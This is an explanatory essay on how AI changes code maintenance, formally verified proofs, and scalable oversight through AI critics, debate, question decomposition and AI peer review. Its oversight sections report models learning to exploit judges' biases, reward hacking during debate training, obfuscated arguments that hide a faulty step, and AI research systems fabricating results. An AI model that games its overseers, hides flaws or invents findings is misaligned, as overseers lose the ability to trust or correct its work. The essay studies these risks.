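Borg and colleagues ran the closest thing to a CodeThread experiment with human maintainers. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI. Code written with AI assistance took about as long to extend as code written without it, and the quality of the result was similar. The analysis suggests that AI assistance benefited the next developer only slightly, if at all.

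This is reassuring about late-2024 assistants, which mostly completed lines of code or answered questions while a person decided how to build the feature. It is much weaker evidence about agents that write whole features on their own.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested people on code they had produced. They gave 54 computer-science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their code and had 20 minutes to extend it without the agent.

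The agent group did better on the first task but understood its code much less well. Its advantage largely disappeared in the extension task, even though it started from more complete programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse on the extension. This last comparison may be biased, because students who did as well with only the chatbot were probably stronger programmers, and the background quiz may not fully correct for this.

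The two experiments are compatible. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, the maintainers in both groups were new to the code, so nobody had the advantage of having written it. When an agent writes the code, the person who asked for it can be almost as new to it as everyone else. A design that relies on its author remembering why something is there may therefore work less well for agent code, even if the code is identical to what a person would have written.

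### Should standards change if AI does the maintenance?

Trivedi and Schmitt used six pairs of code bases to test whether tidy code still helps an AI agent, which can read a long, repetitive file without getting bored. The two code bases in each pair behaved the same, but one broke far fewer style and structure rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the cleaner version and ten times on the messier one. It passed the tests equally often on both, but on the cleaner code it processed 7–8% less text and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

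Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the program they used to define clean code. Even so, they report modest savings. If an agent's work on a task costs $2, cleaner code saves about 15 cents, which would rarely cover the cost of a large clean-up. The stronger reason to keep code clean is that people still have to read it.

Designing for agents may also require different choices. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) had agents write libraries (collections of code for other programs to use) and scored each library by how well other agents could build programs with it. Claude Opus 5.5's libraries scored 4.9% above established human-made ones, but agents reproduced the existing library's design in 11 of the benchmark's 15 tasks. The designers copied less when they were told that only agents would use the library and had to test it on other agents. The programs built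 on their libraries also became shorter, but the libraries scored slightly below the human-made ones. The scores also depend on which agents use the library, so they don't establish a general ranking of designs.

Faster maintenance does not by itself favour either version of the engineer's routine. If AI made all the work ten times as fast, the condition would become 6*p* − 3*q* > 2, which holds for the same values of *p* and *q* as before. The choice changes only if AI speeds up some of the work more than the rest. If AI speeds up writing more than checking, it favours the version that is quicker to check, which is the direct one unless somebody needs new rules.

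CodeThread suggests one standard that would help maintainers of either kind. Code authors could state what a function does with missing or invalid input and which errors it raises, and add tests for both. A reviewer can check this without predicting which features people will want.

### When reviewers disagree

Some reviewers disagree because they want the code for different purposes. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a measure of software can only be more or less appropriate for a given purpose, user and context. A library that thousands of people rely on is badly engineered if it lacks tests, but a notebook that a researcher will run once is not. If one reviewer thinks the data-splitting routine is for a single paper and another expects the whole group to use it for years, they can prefer different versions and both be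 right for the purpose they have in mind.

Other disagreements involve a mistake. A reviewer may think that adding a punctuation rule to the direct version would take ten minutes when it would take an hour. As with the safety researchers' disputes over proposals, it helps to find out what the disagreement is about. The engineer could tell both reviewers who will use the routine, for how long, and which later requests to consider. If they then agree, they had been judging for different purposes or expecting different requests. If they still disagree about how much work a request would take, someone can make that change to both versions and compare how long each takes. An agent could do this several times in an afternoon, although its times may not match a person's.

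Researchers who score AI code against a human solution also need to allow for other good solutions. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which agents will redo thousands of past fixes, and the researchers will compare where the agents and the original developers changed the code. They treat the human fix as a practical reference rather than the only correct answer, and will inspect a sample of the differences to separate errors from equally good alternatives.

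Agreement can also hide a mistake. If everyone in the engineer's group enjoys building flexible systems, they may all overestimate how often anyone will use the flexibility. The project's history can help check this. If the group has built 20 extension points like the list of rules, and later work has used three of them, then 15% is a better starting estimate for *p* than 50%. At 15%, the extensible version would not be worth the extra 20 minutes, even if nobody asked to compare records in pairs.

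## Does a machine-checked proof remove the need for human judgement?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Programs did nearly all of the checking. The main exception was the statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

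### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof begins with a formal statement, a claim precise enough for a program to check a proof of it. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, use this example:

```lean
theorem am_gm (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
  Real.sqrt (a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2
```

The first line introduces two real numbers and assumes neither is negative. The second line is the claim, √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2. To prove it on paper, we can use the fact that a square is never negative, so (√*a* − √*b*)² ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives *a* − 2√(*ab*) + *b* ≥ 0, and rearranging gives the claim.

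In Lean, every step of a proof must follow from a rule of logic, a definition or a theorem that has already been proved. For example, the library theorem that turns √(*ab*) into √*a* × √*b* applies only when *a* is not negative, so the proof has to cite that assumption, `ha`. A person or an AI can find the steps in any way, even by guessing. We don't have to trust the author, because a small program called the kernel, which we do have to trust, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

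An author can still leave a gap, marked "sorry", or add an axiom, which is an assumption without a proof. A command lists everything a theorem assumes, and for the Riemann hypothesis it listed only Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel, the program that checks the proof, could also have a bug. To guard against that, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran two other independently written kernels, and both accepted the full proof.

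### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that customers can't withdraw more money than they have, and writes this:

```lean
theorem no_overdraft (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
  0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := Nat.zero_le _
```

The kernel accepts the theorem for every balance and withdrawal, including a balance of 2 and a withdrawal of 3. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). None of these are negative, so Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. The programmer has proved only that a natural number is never below zero. The right claim is `withdrawal ≤ balance`, which can't be proved unless the theorem also assumes something that rules out withdrawals larger than the balance.

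Lean also defines any number divided by zero as 0. A theorem stating that a program's error rate, `errors / checks`, is at most 1% would therefore be true if nobody ran any checks.

These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent. Every function has to return some value for every input of the right type, and theorems that need a nonzero divisor, such as (*a*/*b*) × *b* = *a*, include that as a condition. The conventions are a problem only for readers who expect the symbols to have their usual meaning.

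A small change to the assumptions can also change what a theorem covers. If the inequality above assumed only that *a* + *b* ≥ 0, it would also cover pairs such as 10 and −1. Lean sets the square root of their product, −10, to 0, which is less than 4.5, so the theorem still holds, but it now includes cases that make no sense in ordinary real arithmetic. If the theorem instead assumed that both numbers are at least 1, it would leave out every pair with a number below 1. Mickus and Petkevičius give that version no credit as a proof of the original claim, even though the kernel would accept it.

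### What the kernel leaves open

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions about a checked proof:

1. Is every step valid?
2. Does the formal statement mean what people intended?
3. Does the result matter?

The kernel settles only the first question. A program can also compare two formal statements, and two such programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. But checking mechanically whether Mathlib's version is right would require another formal version to compare it with, and somebody would then have to judge whether that one is right. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that this chain of checks always ends in human judgement.

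Their argument shows that the chain must end in a judgement, but not that a person has to make it. An AI model can also read a paper and a formal statement and decide whether they match. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the matches that Gemini 3.8 Flash reported were false, because the formal version was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but recognised only 52.4% of the real matches.

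People make these mistakes too. The Flyspeck project produced a formal proof that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Its leader, Thomas Hales, had bounded the density within a radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*. As Kallel and El Louadi recount, a reader noticed in 2017 that *c* could differ between packings, although the intended claim needed one *c* for all of them. Both versions give the 74% limit, because *c*/*r* shrinks to zero as *r* grows. But we need the intended version to work out how large *r* must be for a given accuracy without knowing the packing.

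The number of checked theorems is also a poor measure of progress on a problem. Mickus and Petkevičius examined a project on faster ways to multiply large numbers, in which the kernel had accepted about 88% of the entries. Five of its ten subprojects were marked "Proved", but two of those had proved only special cases of the full claim. In one session on an unsolved part, an AI model proved 21 new theorems but got no closer to the target.

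### The ten OpenAI results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Most of the problems had been open for decades. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs took up 20.6 MB, while the statements that people need to read took up only 55.6 KB, about 0.26% of the total.

Those 55.6 KB are harder to read than their size suggests. They contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions that OpenAI's model wrote specially for them. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning of the term, and so must know both the subject and Lean. One statement file, on a problem about arranging points on spheres, has 60 definitions, while another has three.

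The Riemann proof is far longer, but its statement uses definitions that experts had already vetted. The length of a proof therefore matters much less to human readers than the number of unfamiliar definitions in its statement. Some new definitions are unavoidable because a library doesn't contain every concept, but Kallel and El Louadi recommend using the library's definitions wherever they exist.

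OpenAI's records describe the release as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that a person may have read the statements anyway. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which covers a theorem in quantum computing, reports human review more openly. AI agents wrote all the Lean code, but the project team and an author of the original paper read the main statement and every definition it relied on.

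### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results concerns groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. They can also use a group to build an object called its von Neumann algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that two different groups of a certain kind never have the same algebra. OpenAI's model produced an infinite family of different groups that share an algebra.

A critique of the disproof appeared within a day. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, later quoted its abstract, which calls the disproof invalid and the conjecture still open. The critic claimed to have traced 37,000 lines of Lean code, found two separate faults and confirmed both in Lean. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the critic objected that OpenAI's groups lacked the infinite conjugacy class property, which the conjecture requires.

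A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and other commentators found an apparent mistake in its group theory. The critique seemed to be machine-generated, and the critic's institution appeared to exist only as a website. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi wrote that the dispute was unresolved and that some people had tried to settle it by asking AI models who was right.

Both sides had Lean proofs. A statement and its opposite can't both have valid proofs unless Lean is inconsistent, so at least one side must have proved something different from what it claimed. Kallel and El Louadi point out that OpenAI's formal statement includes the disputed property, with its standard definition, but they think an expert must still decide whether the theorems used to establish it apply to OpenAI's groups. That seems wrong, because Lean's kernel rejects a proof that applies a theorem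 to a group that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

The definitions are more open to doubt. The conjecture also requires groups to have "property (T)", and OpenAI's definition tests this only on a restricted collection of mathematical spaces. The restriction should be harmless, because the groups in question are countable and need testing only on fairly small spaces, but it takes a specialist to see that.

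In *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) then built a different pair of groups that share an algebra, so the conjecture is false whether or not OpenAI's proof is correct. AI models had found most of the construction under Zhou's guidance, and Zhou had a draft by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's single pair doesn't confirm the infinite family, but Zhou describes OpenAI's construction without disputing it, and the reference work MathWorld has adopted the result.

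Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main result. The assessments varied in depth, and only one covered the Connes result. One earlier objection was reasonable for the formula as extracted from the PDF, but the extraction software had dropped a line above a symbol, which turned the manuscript's probability of failure into a probability of success.

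### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof can confirm a theorem without confirming the paper that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Astra's Lean version used the correct factors and passed. Someone who saw only that it had passed might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

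Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's bound is wrong, and they accept that the Lean proof establishes the final theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere can't rely on the Lean proof to support it.

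A paper can also contain claims that its Lean proof doesn't cover. In December, OpenAI released six papers about shapes with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one such shape. That is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also include the claim that infinitely many exist, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

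### A proof that people reworked

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, nine mathematicians posted a shorter version of the proof, which they had checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). The paper also traces the proof's key ideas to earlier mathematicians and includes reflections from several of the nine.

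Checking a proof by hand took scarce expert time. But readers have to understand the objects in a proof to follow it line by line, so they are likely to notice if the statement is not the one they care about. Kallel and El Louadi argue that mechanical checking removes this incidental check. Somebody then has to check the statement separately, which is less rewarding because reading a statement without its proof teaches no new technique.

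Readers can also judge whether a result matters, which a kernel can't do. Kallel and El Louadi report that one of the nine mathematicians, W. T. Gowers, indicated he would recommend the unit distance result for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Four weeks after the Connes result was released, they found no public record of a specialist reading its 223-line formal statement and saying what it meant.

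### Is a correct result enough?

In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argued that solving open problems was only ever a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. It worked well as a proxy while proofs were scarce, but Tao thinks that pursuing solutions alone has become harmful now that AI can produce proofs in large numbers.

*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment from the lecture. Suppose an AI produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness, and the treatment passes a phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually comes before approval, but nobody understands how the AI found it. The question is how comfortable people would be taking it. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it.

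The critics are right that a patient can benefit from a treatment nobody fully understands. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work. Mathematics has an even stronger example. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's 17-million-line proof removes that assumption, so the theorems now hold without it, even if nobody ever reads the proof.

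Hullman, a computer scientist, answers that the debate wrongly treats understanding as a state of mind, which makes it seem optional compared with a cure. She worries about what happens when something goes wrong. The AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. If patients later relapse, someone who knows how the treatment works has a better chance of finding out why. Likewise, if researchers can't explain the claims in their own paper, nobody can answer for those claims when they fail.

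This argument is much stronger for the treatment than for the Riemann hypothesis. Once experts have vetted a mathematical statement and several kernels have accepted its proof, little can still go wrong. But a formal certificate for a treatment can cover only a mathematical model of the body, and the model may be wrong.

Understanding also helps people find new results. Another of OpenAI's ten results was the first example of a "non-sofic" group. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two later papers in which researchers studied how it worked and used the same mechanism to build more examples. This benefit alone doesn't require human understanding, because a future AI might build such examples without it. Tao and the critics may want different things from mathematics, in which case no proof could settle their disagreement.

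### Verified software

Programmers can also use proof checkers to show that code meets a specification, a formal description of what the code should do. Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every possible input. But a specification, like a mathematical statement or a set of tests, can poorly express what people intended.

Suppose the engineer asks for a formal proof that the agent's data-splitting routine works. Each row below adds a requirement to the ones above it.

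| Requirement in the specification | A bad routine that still meets it |
|---|---|
| No record appears in both parts | Returns two empty parts |
| Every distinct record appears in one part | Puts every record in the training part |
| The test part contains a fifth of the distinct records | Puts the easiest fifth in the test part |
| The routine chooses the test records at random | Treats two records as distinct if one has a stray space |

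The final routine has the same fault as the agent's first version, but it could still come with a flawless proof. The engineer can correct the specification once she knows about stray spaces.

Kallel and El Louadi say the lesson applies exactly to software and cryptography, and recommend giving named people time to review specifications. The basic problem is the same, but software is often harder. Number theorists had a settled statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it, whereas a software team may discover what it wants only after people start using the program. The specification may also be nearly as long as the code, so the team may not see the huge reduction in reading that Kallel and El Louadi found in OpenAI's files. The proof also assumes the hardware and surrounding software behave as the specification describes.

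Formal proof is therefore most useful for parts of a system with short, stable requirements, such as a rule that one customer can never read another's files. It would help the engineer much less with the honesty paper. Lean could confirm that the paper's statistical formulas follow from their assumptions, but nobody has a formal definition of honesty in a language model that would let Lean check its main claim.

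## Can AI help people judge without becoming the judge?

The engineer can't use a proof checker to determine whether the honesty paper supports its main claim, but she can ask other AI systems for help. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that try to let people supervise AI work they could not judge well alone. An AI critic can look for faults in the paper, two AI models can argue about whether its claim is true, or a model can split the claim into smaller questions that she can check. She still formally gives the verdict in each case.

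### An AI critic that points out faults

An AI critic reads the work and lists possible faults. A person checks each one against the work, then decides whether to approve the work. This makes her judgment more accurate only if the critic finds faults she would have missed, she can tell real faults from invented ones, and she keeps looking for others herself.

Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of faults on her own. An AI critic points out 60% of all faults, and she recognises 90% of those as real, so she catches 54% if she only works through its list. If she also searches as carefully as before, and her misses are independent of the critic's, she catches 77%. If she only works through the list and wrongly dismisses 30% of the real faults on it instead of 10%, she catches 42%, which is less than she would catch without help.

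*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes AI critics that OpenAI trained to review AI-written code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also invented some. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so the people helped mainly by removing false alarms.

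Better critics may not be enough to keep up with better AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are better at criticising work but also produce work that is harder to criticise.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

The most detailed evidence on critics of research comes from a study by Kim and colleagues, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of *Nature*-family papers. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could read the supplementary files, open the code and search the web. A criticism counted as fully positive if the scientists gave it the top rating for correctness, significance and evidence.

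| Average per paper | Fully positive points | Correct points |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer | 48.2% | 92.3% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 36.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 81.9% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human even though more of its points were incorrect, largely because its correct points were more often significant. But the scientists agreed least about significance. When two of them rated the same points, they agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for correctness.

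The percentages also don't reflect how many points each review made. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five points, while human reviews averaged almost nine. In total, the top-rated human reviews received 544 fully positive ratings, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2's. An author who got only the AI review would have received better points on average, but far fewer of them.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. However, the AI reviewers resembled one another. Among pairs of points from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% made the same criticism, compared with 3% for pairs from two human reviewers. All three AI reviewers together raised only about 46% of the humans' points. An AI reviewer is therefore more useful as an addition to a human panel than as a replacement for it. (GPT-5.4 decided which points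 matched, and the team corrected for its error rate using 164 pairs that people had labelled.)

Some of the AI reviewers' mistakes were easy for anyone to check by opening the paper. In 37 comments, the scientists complained that an AI had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude criticised an air-pollution study for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper had an equation to correct that bias.

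The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI lacked knowledge of a field's norms. One GPT-5.2 review included the objection that a particle-physics paper left out details needed to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but called the objection irrelevant because the research centre CERN keeps such material internal. An outsider might agree with the objection. The study used human experts' judgments as the standard, so a reviewer loses points for objecting to a bad practice that a whole field accepts.

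Kim and colleagues then built a benchmark in which an AI model replaces the scientists. The model agreed with a scientist about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than two scientists agreed with each other. Researchers can use the benchmark to test new AI reviewers without recruiting scientists, but the AI judge may have learned to miss the same errors the experts miss.

### Help that came with fewer errors found

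A good list of faults is useful only if it helps people judge better. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social-science paper, find errors in its code or data, and suggest further checks.

The organisers randomly assigned each team to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or under ChatGPT's lead. Members of the AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper, code or data themselves, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

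| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Suggested at least one good check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as the AI-assisted teams. Their lower count of minor errors could be due to chance. Working with ChatGPT may have taken time and attention away from the code, but the experiment can't confirm this. In later interviews, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, yet their teams were not measurably faster at reproducing results or finding a first error.

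The trial ran in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and AI has since become far better at this work. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well AI finds errors in studies of government policy. On the part of their benchmark with single errors, the best models found about 30% of the errors early in 2025 and 99% by July 2026. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on the published data and code of 4,452 economics papers. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the papers or their appendices.

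Today's AI-led teams would therefore probably do much better. But both newer results measure what AI finds, not how accurate people become when they use it. Someone also has to decide which discrepancies matter, which would take one person about 21 months of full-time work at one hour per flagged paper.

### Two AIs argue before a human judge

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's case. A person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Debate can make the judge more accurate only if this is true for the question at hand, the debaters know something she doesn't, and she can recognise a flaw once a debater points it out.

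*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped when only the debaters could read the text. When debaters had no such advantage, the 2024 results were mixed.

Two newer experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser, which the researchers told to argue for the right answer about half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, with 448 sessions for each method. Half the participants held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Carro and colleagues asked about little-known developments in science and technology, and gave each participant either one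 debate or one adviser. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

| Share of correct verdicts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

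Debate helped in both experiments, while the single adviser did not. The COVID-19 result is stronger. In the other experiment, the 57.6% represents 53 correct verdicts out of 92, too few to rule out guessing, and some of the gain may have occurred because accuracy was low by chance at the start.

The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions, people chose the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser argued for it and 37% of the time when it didn't. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% for debate. Debate therefore looks most useful when the adviser is often wrong or has a reason to mislead.

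Carro and colleagues also combined several people's verdicts after a debate. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they gave only 28% of the verdicts.

Results were mixed when an AI was the judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be chance. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one.

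*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in a study with 369 people that rhetorical techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

If developers train models to win debates, the models may learn to exploit such weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems and a weaker AI model as the judge. When they rewarded a model only for convincing the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. When they also trained the model to act as a critic and attack its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when they used the correct answers for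 training.

This worked only because the team limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. The limit also rules out longer explanations that a judge might need. The experiment did not include human judges, who might react differently to long attacks.

Debate may also become less reliable as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate performed best, but oversight failed more often in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

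### Breaking a question into parts

The engineer could also ask an AI to divide the honesty paper's claim into smaller questions, and divide those again until she can answer each one. She would then combine her answers into a verdict. This works only if she can judge every part, the parts together settle the whole question, and her mistakes don't accumulate.

False objections accumulate quickly. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of sound parts, and these errors are independent, she will raise at least one false objection in about a third of sound papers with 20 parts.

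The AI might break the review of the honesty paper into three questions. Did the code calculate the reported scores? Did both models answer the same test questions? Did the score rise because the model became more honest, or only because it knew more? She can check the first two from the files, but the third is almost as hard as the question she started with. If the AI leaves it out, she can answer every question on the list correctly and still approve a flawed paper.

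An AI could also split a false argument into parts that each look plausible, so that nobody can find the faulty one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 theoretical proposal for dealing with it.

Dividing the work itself is easier to test. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out social-science research from question to finished paper. In 100 runs, the agents did every stage on their own. In another 100, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish.

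| | Agents alone | Fixed code and human approval |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical failure | 72% | 16% |
| Question could be answered with the data | 37% | 83% |
| Credible method for cause and effect | 31% | 65% |
| Results and text consistent | 29% | 78% |

The difference is large, but the 16% makes the second group look more reliable than it was, since 35% of its runs still lacked a credible method. Some of the improvement came from the fixed code, and a further 80 runs suggested that the code and the human approvals each helped. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the approvers spent, what they looked at or whether different people would have made the same decisions. The experiment therefore supports this way of organising research, but doesn't show how well the approvers judged.

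### When the AI reviewer decides

An organiser with too many papers to read may let AI reviewers make the first selection. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on papers that six AI research systems wrote from summaries of eight award-winning machine-learning papers. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, but eight were too short to review. Three AI reviewers assessed the other 37, and the automated process accepted ten.

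Three human experts then reviewed each accepted paper. Their average ratings were between reject and borderline reject, and they reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. (The abstract gives this figure as 59% of the accepted papers, which is impossible with ten papers.) The experts knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. They did not review the 27 rejected papers, so we can't tell from this study how many good papers the AI reviewers turned down. The research systems also used older models, mostly GPT-4o and o3-mini.

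The human experts may have missed fabrications too. CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers must be invented. Yet the experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate for any system they reviewed. Some of those papers may have contained no experimental results, but the experts were judging manuscripts, and nobody had validated the experiments.

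The choice of AI reviewer can affect the verdict more than the quality of the papers does. *RECLAIM* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which one AI judge rated 14% of AI-written papers comparable to the human originals, while another rated 82% comparable. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed tests can make AI reviewers look more reliable than they are, because authors will adapt their papers to the reviewers.

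### The audit of Saez and Zucman

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman are economists at Berkeley who study inequality and taxes. In October 2026 a website published an AI audit of their work, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had separately examined 138 papers, recalculated the main results and checked the sources. A third AI agent then tried to refute each complaint, discarded the ones it refuted and graded the rest. It also looked for problems the first two had missed.

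The audit lists 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a main figure. Of the major and moderate problems that pushed a result in a clear direction, 97% made the paper's claim look stronger than it should. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) brought the audit to wide attention in a blog post.

*The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Kelkar, who also works at Berkeley, could not find out who had made the audit, and writes that its author shared no data or code. Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and replied that other researchers had examined the audited work for years, and that its code and data were public. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. was more hopeful about AI audits generally, because checking published research has become so cheap. But he argued that replications must be open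 to replication themselves, and that this audit's failure to meet that standard was reason enough to ignore it.

Readers can check some of the audit's complaints without trusting the auditor, so ignoring the audit altogether goes too far. For example, the audit says that a paper on taxing British wealth assumes that everyone with over £100 million pays income tax worth 0.2% of their wealth. According to the audit, the study the paper cites uses 1.2% for people with £100 million to £1 billion, which would lower the estimated revenue from £10 billion to £8 billion. Readers can check this by comparing the paper with the study and redoing the sum.

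Other complaints are about choices that economists can disagree on. One is that a paper treats all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, while government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. Recalculating the result shows how much the choice matters, but not which choice is right. The total of 2,035 includes both these disputes and plain mistakes.

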